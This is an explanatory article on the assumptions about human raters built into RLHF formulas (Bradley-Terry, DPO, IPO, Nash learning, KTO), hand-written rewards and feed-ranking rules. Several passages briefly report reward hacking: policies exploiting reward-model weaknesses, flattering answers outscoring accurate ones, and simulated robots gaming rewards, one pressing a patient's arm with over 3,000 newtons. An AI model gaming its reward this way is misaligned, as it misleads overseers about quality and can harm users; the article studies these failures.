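# Assumptions about human behaviour in AI reward functions and feedback protocols

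## Reward functions, human feedback and the model of the person behind them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that it gets higher scores later. The reward function is the rule that assigns this score to a state, an action or an output. The policy is the rule, usually a statistical one, by which the system picks an action in each situation. A chat assistant's policy is a language model, which picks each next piece of text according to probabilities. The reward function for a chess program can be as short as "one point for a win", but nobody has found a comparably short rule for a good conversation.

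Since the late 2010s, developers have usually got round this by asking people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users, judge the system's outputs, and the system trains on a reward that a computer has learned from their judgements. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control (the mathematics of steering machines). Its chapter *The Nature of Preferences* shows why developers wanted the method by printing two chat assistants' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A program can check the answer to a question about who is president, but it can only learn from readers which poem is better. Developers still use judgements of this kind. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data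 among the text used in reinforcement learning.

A behavioural assumption is a claim about how people will act or decide that must be true for a rule or reward to work as intended. Developers have to make such assumptions whether they write the reward by hand or learn it from raters. A reward that counts clicks works only if clicks mean what the developer thinks they mean. RLHF works only if raters' choices carry information about what the assistant ought to do and the developer interprets those choices correctly.

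### How RLHF works, followed through one pair of answers

Suppose a user pastes a job application letter into a chat assistant and asks whether it is ready to send. The letter is good, but its second paragraph names the wrong company. The policy produces two possible replies. Answer A tells the user in one sentence to correct the company name and then send the letter. Answer B is a warm paragraph about the letter's tone and structure that ends by wishing the user luck.

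A rater reads the request and both answers and picks the better answer. The developer stores the pair with the rater's choice, and repeats this for many other requests and raters.

Next, the developer uses the stored choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. It is often a copy of the language model with its last layer changed. Training on each choice raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and after enough choices the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

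Finally, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores each one when it is complete, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe this sequence for language models and criticise developers for seldom publishing or evaluating the reward model.

Reward models are used because people are too slow to judge everything a system does in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the modern form of the method, describes training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model standing in for the raters, people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of one person's time was enough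 to teach a simulated robot a backflip. However, a policy training against a finished reward model has no contact with the raters, only with what the reward model has learned about them. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new comparisons during training, partly to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

### Three places for an assumption about people

A behavioural assumption can enter through a hand-written reward, the way the developer collects feedback, or the formula that converts feedback into reward.

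Assumptions about the user are easiest to see in a hand-written reward function. Suppose the developer of the letter-checking assistant uses no raters and instead writes a rule that gives an answer one point if the user clicks the "copy" button under it, and nothing otherwise. The developer assumes that a click means the user is satisfied. Answer B leaves the user thinking the letter is finished, so he copies the praise to show a friend. Answer A sends him back to his document to fix the company name, and he never clicks. B gets the point, though A did him more good. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or articles to show people, have long relied on a similar assumption. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that much of the research on these systems aims to show people what they are most likely to engage with, and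 presumes that this is also what they find most rewarding. Lambert and colleagues list other signals of this type, including how long a page stays open and whether a user repeats a question to a chatbot.

When people rate a system's outputs, the feedback protocol can also contain unstated assumptions. They can lie in any part of it: who is asked, what they see, what question they answer, which answers they may give and how the developer combines the results. A rater with ten seconds for the letter may never notice the company name. If so, her vote for B reflects only what she had time to read, while the protocol relies on the assumption that she would read everything. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors got a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. They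 could choose a clip, mark the two as equally good, or declare them impossible to compare. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left the incomparable pairs out of the data. Each of those choices is sensible, and each involves an assumption about people, for instance that the system can learn nothing from the pairs they cannot compare.

Feedback depends as much on what raters can see as on how long they look. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) recount a case in which a system learned a behaviour that looked right only from the raters' camera angle. There is also no standard question to ask raters. Lambert and colleagues describe some developers who ask for the better of two answers, others who ask for a ranking of several, and others who ask for scores as well as a ranking.

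The conversion formula gets the least attention outside the field, probably because it looks like plain mathematics.

### The formula and its β

A stored choice such as "the rater picked B" is not yet a reward. To get from one to the other, the developer needs a human model, meaning an assumed relation between what a person wants and the choices the person makes. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution from physics. It holds that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

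P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward of the option)

The assumed person is more likely to choose better options but sometimes chooses worse ones, and the worse a mistake is, the less often she makes it. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably she chooses the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best.

When there are only two options the formula becomes

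P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. With β = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model, and it is what most reward models train on. Only the gap between the rewards counts, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. Training then looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. If the reward model scores A and B equally, the formula gives that choice a probability of one half and the penalty is 0.69. If it scores the chosen answer one point higher, the penalty falls to 0.31.

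Kaufmann and colleagues derive the exponential formula in a way that makes the assumed person easier to picture. Each option has a true value to her, but she perceives it with some random error and takes whichever option looks best at that moment. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, her choices follow the formula exactly. They also explain that almost any feedback can be modelled as a choice. When a person halts a robot halfway through a movement, for example, the model represents this as a preference for stopping there over letting the movement continue.

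If 731 of 1,000 raters prefer the flattering answer B to answer A, the developer cannot infer B's reward relative to A's from these data alone, because the inference also depends on β.

| β assumed | Share predicted to prefer the better answer when the reward gap is 1 | Reward gap inferred when 73.1% prefer one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 2 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.5 |

With β = 1, a gap of 1 predicts that 73.1% of raters will choose B, so the developer concludes that B is worth one point more than A. A developer who thinks raters are more reliable, and sets β = 2, infers a gap of only 0.5 from the same 73.1%, because a gap of 1 would have led 88.1% of raters to choose B.

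If β were the same for every rater and every question, the disagreement would be mostly harmless, because doubling β halves all the gaps and leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Problems arise when reliability varies. Suppose raters are good at judging tone (β = 2) and poor at catching factual slips (β = 0.5), and that in separate comparisons 73.1% prefer the warmer answer and 73.1% prefer the more accurate one. The underlying gaps are then 0.5 for warmth and 2 for accuracy. A reward model fitted with β = 1 throughout puts both gaps at 1, and an assistant trained on it will give warmth and accuracy equal weight, although accuracy mattered four times as much to these raters.

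Collecting more choices of the same kind cannot correct this, because β and the reward gap enter the formula only as a product. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether any amount of data could single out one reward function. They note that β can be estimated only by using a calibration task whose true rewards the researcher already knows. Most real tasks come with no such calibration task, and the standard model in effect fixes β at 1.

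Christiano and colleagues also changed the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the better clip is obvious. Under that assumption, no predicted preference can exceed 95%, and the 73.1% for answer B implies a reward gap of about 1.13. Direct preference optimization, a later method, trains the policy directly from comparisons without a separate reward model, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still count it among the methods that treat a reward function as a good model of people's preferences.

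### Where the formulas came from

Psychologists, statisticians and economists used these formulas long before anyone used them to train chatbots. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea of a value perceived with error to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, whose model differs from the Boltzmann one only in the assumed distribution of the errors. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model for paired comparisons in 1952. R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived the exponential form in 1959 from an axiom about consistent choice, which holds that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is on offer. Economists use the same mathematics under the name multinomial logit. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

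The formulas are attractive for training machines because of another idea from economics, revealed preference, which holds that an observer can infer what people prefer from what they choose. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences which obey certain consistency axioms can be represented by a single numerical quantity, which a computer can maximise.

A higher score is weaker evidence of improvement for an AI assistant than for a chess player. Elo ratings predict who will win, so a player whose rating rises has generally got better at chess. A reward model predicts which answer raters will pick, so a higher score shows that the assistant has got better at giving answers raters pick, but not necessarily that it has become a better assistant.

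### Describing people and deciding what to pursue

Researchers can test the descriptive claim that people choose roughly as the formula predicts by showing raters more pairs and comparing their choices with the predicted percentages. It is a further, normative claim that these choices show what the assistant should pursue, and no number of choices can confirm it. In the letter example, the formula might perfectly predict the 731 votes for B, but the user would still be sending an application addressed to the wrong company.

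Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate the claim that behaviour approximately maximises a reward from the claim that an aligned system should maximise the satisfaction of a person's preferences. They reject both, though they grant that the first has been very fruitful in economics. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that developers have replaced values with preferences and that researchers have largely adopted the assumption that behaviour reveals goals without considering alternatives. This is too harsh about the choice of formula, since Kaufmann and colleagues catalogue many alternatives to the Boltzmann model. But most of those alternatives still infer a reward from what people choose, so the broader complaint holds. Lambert connects it to an old problem in philosophy, that no "ought" follows from an "is", and to Amartya Sen's 1973 critique of revealed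 preference in economics.

Both kinds of claim can be stated or left unstated. Lambert and colleagues call the explicit premises of RLHF "assumptions" and the ones that practitioners merely act on "presumptions". Among the presumptions they list are that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values, and that one model can represent many people by pooling their choices. Christiano and colleagues state their assumption of a 10% error rate and give a reason for it, and anyone who doubts it can try 5% or 20%. Their formula also adds up reward over a clip, weighting every moment equally. This amounts to assuming that the rater does not care when in the clip things happen, which they mention in a footnote. Developers who use the Bradley-Terry formula in its usual form assume a β of 1, often without mentioning it.

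## What the formulas linking feedback to reward assume about people

Besides assuming a β of 1, the Bradley-Terry formula makes assumptions about what the rater knows, why she votes as she does and how she would choose among three answers instead of two. Several of these are easier to see in a more general formula that also covers other kinds of feedback.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

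Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one formula for feedback as different as a demonstration, a spoken instruction and a press of the off switch. They treat each of these as a Boltzmann-rational choice. To use the formula, a developer has to supply two things. The choice set contains the options that the person supposedly chose from. The grounding translates each option into something the robot could do, because a reward function for robot behaviour has no score for a button press. The probability of a choice c is then

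P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where ψ(c) is the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. If the options are two answers from a chat assistant and each stands for itself, this reduces to the two-option formula, which is Bradley-Terry when β = 1.

Suppose a cleaning robot is driving towards a rug and its owner presses the off switch. Her choice set consists of pressing and doing nothing. Pressing stands for the robot's movements so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for its planned route. If standing still is worth 0 to her and crossing the rug is worth −2, the formula with β = 1 predicts that she will press 88% of the time. The robot's software uses the formula in reverse, treating the press as evidence that the planned route was worse than stopping.

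The robot's inference from being switched off works only if its owner knew where it was heading and switched it off for that reason. If the robot was about to turn away from the rug, or she wanted quiet because her phone rang, it learns something false about rugs. The choice set, meaning the options the robot assumes she had, can also be too small. If she could have steered the robot by hand, switching it off instead was a further choice, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that robots should learn from that choice too.

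A person demonstrating a task isn't given a list of options, so the developer has to assume one. Jeon and colleagues assume that she could choose any route the robot could have followed, with each route standing for itself. This makes a demonstration more informative than a comparison. In their example, a robot has to reach a goal near a rug. If the person compares two routes that both reach the goal and chooses the one that avoids the rug, her choice shows only that she wants the robot to stay off the rug. If she steers the robot around the rug herself, her choice also shows that she values reaching the goal, because the assumed options include routes that never get there. But this extra information is reliable only if she could have chosen those other routes. If the controls prevented sharp turns and forced her to take a clumsy detour, the robot will wrongly infer that she preferred it.

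Nobody observes an imagined choice set, so the developer may get it wrong. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

They also give a reason for the exponential shape. Suppose a developer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. The exponential formula then assumes the least about how the person's mistakes are distributed (in information theory, it has maximum entropy), and a larger average shortfall means a smaller β. This is a good argument for using the formula when one knows nothing else about a person's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that real mistakes follow it.

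Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. This is valid only if each piece depends on the reward and not on the pieces before it. Reward model training makes the same assumption, because the loss adds up a separate penalty for each comparison. The assumption fails when the answers a rater has already read affect her opinion of the next one.

### What Bradley-Terry requires of a rater

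Bradley-Terry allows for a rater's mistakes, but only if they are unbiased. Random mistakes cancel out over many votes, whereas a habit that pushes every vote the same way ends up in the reward. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that most methods for learning from human feedback treat human error as this kind of harmless noise. They want personal, contextual and dynamic models, which account for who the rater is, where she is working and how she changes as she works. Their position paper poses eighteen research questions and reports no experiments, and they concede that better models of people would probably make learning harder. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) adds that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain what people do when researchers know the reward, researchers cannot rely on it to infer the reward from what people do.

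The reward term r(A) does not depend on time, so the formula assumes that preferences are stable. In a later summary of the paper, Lindner (2023) describes the usual assumption as fixed preferences plus a constant amount of noise, and mentions that energy and motivation vary during a session. The term also does not depend on the rater, so the formula uses the same reward for raters who disagree.

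Because each answer has a single score, preferences must also be transitive: a rater who prefers A to B and B to C has to prefer A to C. The formula is stricter still, because the gaps between scores add up. If 73.1% of votes favour A over B and 73.1% favour B over C, each gap is 1, so A must lead C by 2 and win 88.1% of the votes. If A won only 60% against C, the order would still be transitive, but the formula would be wrong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states that people violate transitivity in practice. That is too confident for individuals, as psychologists have studied the question for decades without settling it. Groups can certainly violate it, because consistent individuals can produce a cycle when their votes are pooled.

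Using a single β assumes equal reliability, and the earlier example of warmth and accuracy showed what happens when that assumption is false. A single β also cannot represent a question that is both difficult and important. The wrong company name in the application letter matters a great deal but is easy to overlook, and Bradley-Terry treats an error that raters often miss as one that hardly matters.

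The example also shows how much the rater has to know. In the formula, r(A) is the reward of the answer, including whatever happens to the user who follows it, and there is no term for the rater's impression of the answer. If she votes on her impression, the reward model learns to predict impressions. Lindner and El-Assady point out that the situations experts can judge reliably differ from those novices can. The formula also assumes that raters compare options by adding up the reward each one collects, while the rival regret model assumes they judge how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour.

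Finally, the formulas assume that the rater votes for what she prefers and not for the effect her vote will have. A rater who thinks the assistant has become too flattering might vote against every warm answer, including the ones she likes, to train it to flatter less. Something similar seems to happen when people reward and punish robots. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people judged a robot against their expectations, so one person could praise it and another reprimand it for the same performance. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected.

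### The duplicated answer

The remaining assumption is Luce's axiom, independence from irrelevant options: a third answer must not change the odds between A and B. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, each with a reward of 0. The exponential of 0 is 1, so with β = 1 the formula gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2

Now the developer adds B′, which is B with two words swapped. It has the same reward, and the formula gives

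P(A) = 1 / (1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3

This prediction is implausible, because if half the raters like A for its bluntness, they have no reason to abandon it when the warm answer comes in two versions. More realistically, A would keep its half, and B and B′ would get a quarter each. The formula goes wrong because it gives each option an independent error, and so gives B′ a separate chance to beat A, even though whatever attracts a real rater to B also attracts them to B′.

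Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, make the same point with the words "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at someone's favourite pet. They argue that the problem is general in language, since almost any message can be reworded with virtually the same meaning. They also work out the effect on training when 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and each question offers two answers of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. The two popular answers get 30% of the votes each, while the unpopular answer gets 40%. A reward model fitted to these votes puts the unpopular answer ahead by 0.29, the logarithm of 4/3. With one answer of each kind, the popular answer would have led by 0.41. An assistant that already tends to write popular answers makes the problem worse, because their supporters' votes are split among more answers.

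Xu and colleagues also tested this on a working reward model. They collected GPT-3.5 answers and more informative GPT-4 answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and used GPT-4 to simulate annotators who chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When trained on 800 comparisons with one answer from each system, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When trained on 800 comparisons with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did worse than guessing, with accuracy below 50%. This is good evidence that the mechanism works in a real training run, but the test used only one prompt and no human raters.

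With standard reward models the problem arises only when raters choose from three or more answers, so the common practice of showing two avoids it. Some other methods have the problem even when raters compare only two. One is inclusive learning, which is meant to make a system's answers mirror the range of opinion and treats the probability of a text as its reward. In an example by Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer a message that can be worded in ten ways. If the rival message also has ten versions, the trained system produces the preferred message 60% of the time. If the rival has a hundred versions, that falls to 13%. The researchers expect such methods to favour long answers, because a long message has more paraphrases than a short one.

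### From the 10% error rate to DPO and IPO

Researchers have altered the formula several times since 2017, often for practical reasons, and most alterations also changed the assumed person. The earliest is the 10% rate of random answers that Christiano and colleagues added. Their likelihood is

P(A preferred to B) = 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Mistakes no longer have to vanish on obvious questions, but everyone's attention must lapse at the same rate. The change matters most for freak votes. If A leads B by 10 points and one rater picks B, plain Bradley-Terry imposes a penalty of 10 and training moves the scores to accommodate her. With the error rate added, the penalty is about 3 and hardly depends on the scores, so her vote has almost no effect. The other assumptions about the rater stay as they were.

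Direct preference optimisation (DPO) came in 2023. In ordinary RLHF, the policy maximises its reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, which is the language model as it was before this stage. The weight of the penalty is τ here, although many papers call it β as well. The policy that does best under this arrangement gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ), where π_ref is the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this equation round to express the reward through the policy π:

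r(y) = τ × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for all answers to one request, so it cancels in the reward gap and the developer can train the policy on the votes directly with the loss

DPO loss = −log σ(τ × h)

Here h is how much training has shifted the log odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. At h = 0 the odds are the same as under the reference policy, and at h = 1 they are about 2.7 times as high.

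The loss is the Bradley-Terry penalty with τ × h in place of the reward gap, so DPO makes the same assumptions about the rater. Raheja and Pochhi distinguish two approximations in RLHF. The first turns comparisons into scores, and the second relies on a reward model to score answers unlike those in its training data. DPO removes only the second, which is an assumption about machines. Xu and colleagues prove that DPO fails in the same way as a reward model when raters choose among three or more answers and the popular ones split the vote.

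Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) later in 2023. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they had noticed that the policy with the highest Bradley-Terry reward need not be the one that raters would most often prefer, and that DPO can push a policy towards giving the same answer every time. IPO instead maximises the chance that a rater prefers the policy's answer to one from a fixed comparison policy, again minus τ times the drift. The resulting loss is

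IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

The two losses differ in the example where 731 of 1,000 raters preferred the flattering answer B. With τ = 0.1, the DPO loss for these votes is lowest at h = 10 and the IPO loss at about h = 2.3. If all 1,000 raters choose B, the IPO loss is lowest at h = 5, but the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows. Under Bradley-Terry, the best fit to a unanimous vote is an infinite gap in reward, and the vote on a pair judged by only one rater is always unanimous.

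IPO therefore drops the logistic curve and no longer requires every answer to have a score from which all the percentages follow. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out that the method even allows cyclic preferences. IPO instead assumes that an answer's share of votes measures how good it is. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that it also sets the same target for every pair, whether the chosen answer was slightly or vastly better.

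The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes IPO as free of any preference model. This is true of the mathematics but could mislead readers interested in raters. IPO still depends on raters who are informed, have stable preferences, and vote for what they prefer. If they overlook the company name, IPO will train the assistant to overlook it too.

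### Nash learning

Nash learning also gives up the idea that each answer has a score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two answers together and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy with the best worst case against any rival policy π′:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

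This is a Nash equilibrium in game theory, hence the name. The preference model trains on votes with the same kind of logarithmic penalty as a reward model, but it can represent a cycle of preferences.

In one of their examples, there are three answers and three equally large groups of people. One group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs, so every answer beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. If the first group is instead one percentage point smaller than a third, and the others grow to make up for it, a Bradley-Terry reward model gives answer 1 a slightly higher score than the others. A policy that maximises this score always gives answer 1, while the Nash policy gives answers 1 and 2 about 33.8% of the time each and answer 3 about 32.3%.

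Munos and colleagues believe the mixture better reflects the diversity of people's preferences. It is less sensitive to small changes in the population, but it does not match answers to people, so a member of the first group still gets answer 1 about a third of the time. Preferring the policy with the best worst case is a decision about how to combine people's preferences, and observing raters could not show that it is right.

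Nash learning drops transitivity and the logistic curve but, like Bradley-Terry, assumes that P(A preferred to B) = 1 − P(B preferred to A). This assumption fails if raters tend to pick whichever answer they read first. The experiments do little to test the assumptions about people, because Munos and colleagues used another language model to compare the trained systems' summaries. Nash learning is also closely related to IPO. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a simple version in which the policy plays against itself and finds it equivalent to a form of IPO that collects new comparisons during training.

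### KTO and prospect theory

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) is the only one of these methods that takes its model of people from experiments in psychology. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles, holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. In the 1992 version, the value of an amount z at the median of their subjects was

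v = z^0.88 for a gain, and v = −2.25 × z^0.88 for a loss

A gain of 100 dollars is then worth 57.5 and a loss of 100 dollars is worth −129.5, so a loss weighs more than twice as much as an equal gain. Because the exponent is below 1, each additional dollar matters less than the one before.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted this curve to single answers that a person has marked good or bad. Let s = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which measures how much more likely training has made the answer, and let z₀ be the average of this quantity over the policy's own answers. The loss is

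λ_good × [1 − σ(τ × (s − z₀))] for an answer marked good

λ_bad × [1 − σ(τ × (z₀ − s))] for an answer marked bad

KTO keeps little of the original measurement. It replaces the exponent of 0.88, which made training numerically unstable, with a logistic function. It also replaces the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 with two weights that the developer sets, and if these are equal there is no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out prospect theory's account of how people distort probabilities, reasoning that people never see the full range of answers a model might give. Yet they set the reference point at the average over that same range. Jeon and colleagues had also used a reference point for reward and punishment, but theirs was what the person expected, whereas KTO computes its own from the policy.

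KTO doesn't use comparisons, so the problem of duplicates cannot arise in the same form. It adds the assumption that raters judge an answer "good" or "bad" relative to the system's typical answer. Developers who convert old comparisons into KTO data also assume that every chosen answer was good and every rejected one bad. In the letter example, answer B would get 731 "good" marks and 269 "bad" ones, though some of the 269 raters may have thought both answers were fine.

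With models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, although it uses a weaker signal. But this is poor evidence that raters' minds work as KTO assumes. Kahneman and Tversky measured their curve with gambles for money, and Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the quality of the trained models, not the shape of raters' judgements. In the same paper, a method that simply gave chosen answers +1 and rejected answers −1 did as well as DPO at every size but the largest, so a loss function can evidently train a good model without accurately describing the people who supplied the data.

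### Which formulas are in use in 2026

All these methods date from 2017 to 2024, and researchers still build on them. *MR-Align* (2025) uses a KTO loss to make reasoning models more factual, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* uses IPO to train models against attacks. In their survey of January 2026, Raheja and Pochhi compare seven current methods and class four as resting on Bradley-Terry, including ordinary RLHF, DPO and GRPO. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others in a batch, belongs in this group only when its rewards come from a model trained on comparisons. It works equally well with rewards from a program that checks the answer. It is harder to establish which methods the largest developers use. Raheja and Pochhi write as background that the standard RLHF method underlies GPT-4 and Claude, but they do not document which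 loss any company uses in 2026.

The assumptions are testable whichever method a developer picks, and most of the tests need only raters and some pairs of answers.

| Assumption | Formula that contains it | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the person's options | Reward-rational choice: the sum over c′ | People were weighing options outside the set, or did not know about some inside it |
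| Preferences are stable | All methods: no term for time | A rater's share of votes for A drifts from one session to the next |
| Preferences are transitive and gaps add up | Bradley-Terry, DPO: r(A) − r(C) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] | Votes form a cycle, or A beats B and B beats C with 73.1% each but A does not beat C with about 88.1% |
| Raters are equally reliable on all questions | Bradley-Terry, DPO: one β for every pair | Where researchers know the true rewards, error rates differ between pairs with the same gap |
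| Attention lapses at a constant rate | Christiano and colleagues: 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(gap) | Error rates on obvious pairs differ between raters, tasks or times of day |
| Raters know the outcomes | All methods: a vote or mark counts as a judgement of the answer itself | Votes change once raters learn the facts or see what happened to the user |
| Raters do not teach or vote strategically | All methods: no term for a vote's effect on training | Votes change when raters learn how the developer will use them |
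| Irrelevant options make no difference | Bradley-Terry with three or more answers: P(A)/P(B) = exp(r(A) − r(B)) in every choice set | Adding a paraphrase of B changes the odds between A and B |
| The share of votes measures how good an answer is | IPO: reward = average chance of beating a comparison answer | Raters care far more about some pairs than about others with the same split of votes |
| Order of presentation makes no difference | Bradley-Terry, DPO, IPO, Nash learning: P(A preferred to B) = 1 − P(B preferred to A) | Swapping the positions of A and B changes the result |
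| Raters judge against the system's typical answer | KTO: σ(τ × (s − z₀)) | Raters keep to a fixed standard as the system's answers improve |

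## What hand-written rewards, rater instructions and AI judges assume about people

A developer who writes a reward function by hand needs no formula for raters' choices, because there are no votes to convert. The assumptions are instead about the developer, who has to predict what a system will do to earn the reward. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes how this works. The developer starts with an expectation about which situations the system should reach and which it should avoid, imagines how the system would act under a candidate reward, and accepts the reward if the imagined behaviour meets the expectation. The reward is misspecified if the real system can maximise it without meeting the expectation. That can happen because the developer is wrong about what the system can do, or because people are bad at working out what maximising a reward will lead to.

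Mechergui and Sreedharan prove by example that sometimes no reward function is both acceptable to the designer and correct. In their simplest example, a robot has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has the switches mixed up, so any reward she would accept makes the robot press the wrong one. But the example depends on rewarding the press itself. If she could reward arrival in the safe state, the robot would find the right switch despite her mistake.

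This is a reason to reward results rather than intermediate steps, but designers often reward the steps because a system rewarded only for success can take very long to learn. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, write rewards for a small grid world. The agent has 200 time steps and should spend as few of them hungry as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, the agent gets thirsty at random, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

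A reward of one point for every step without hunger and zero otherwise is correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added rewards meant to guide the agent, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in some layouts. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. These are reasonable ratings of the four states, but a learning algorithm adds the rewards up, so the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking until time runs out. Most participants (83%) ranked states by how good they were, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would accumulate.

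Designers usually handle such failures by trial and error. Booth and colleagues found that 22 of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that described their process had done the same. But trial and error can only correct failures that appear in the trials. In the grid world, 25 of the 30 rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 still worked when they were in opposite corners.

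One response is to trust the written reward less. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. This suits the 11 participants whose rewards failed only in the hard layouts, but is less suited to the other five, whose rewards failed in the easy layouts too. Another response is to compare the reward with a person's preferences over the resulting behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for this, but warns that the result may mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes.

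Language models can now write the reward too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, covers 14 methods in which a model writes a reward as code, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the code. Someone still has to choose the score used to pick the best attempt. Among 67 trained policies for humanoid robots, nine earned more than 75% of the reward that came with the benchmark, but two of the researchers rated all nine unnatural. Robots scripted to hop backwards or rock in place earned about as much. In an itch-scratching task, a high-scoring robot at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

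### What users' actions are supposed to mean

Social media feeds rank posts by a hand-written rule of a similar kind. X describes the score behind its "For You" feed as a weighted combination of predicted user actions, such as the probability of a like or a reply:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The feed shows high-scoring posts, so the rule acts as a reward function even without reinforcement learning. Suppose a like is weighted 1 and a reply 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2, while a post with a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.42. The second post ranks higher, whether the replies are thanks or insults. Using these weights assumes that a reply is worth ten likes to the person who writes it.

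*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) calls this a revealed-preference assumption and works out what happens if users have inconsistent preferences, so that they keep scrolling through things they would rather not watch. In its mathematical model, the platform sees only engagement. Some changes to the content then raise both engagement and users' happiness, and others raise engagement while making users less happy. The platform cannot tell these apart from engagement alone. (Researchers have also measured such gaps on real platforms.)

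*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) names a further assumption, that the environment stays stable and behaves as the designer modelled it. But people change their behaviour in response to the reward. Once people know that replies count for more than likes, some will write posts that provoke replies, and a reply will no longer mean what it did when the designer chose its weight.

### A feedback protocol, step by step

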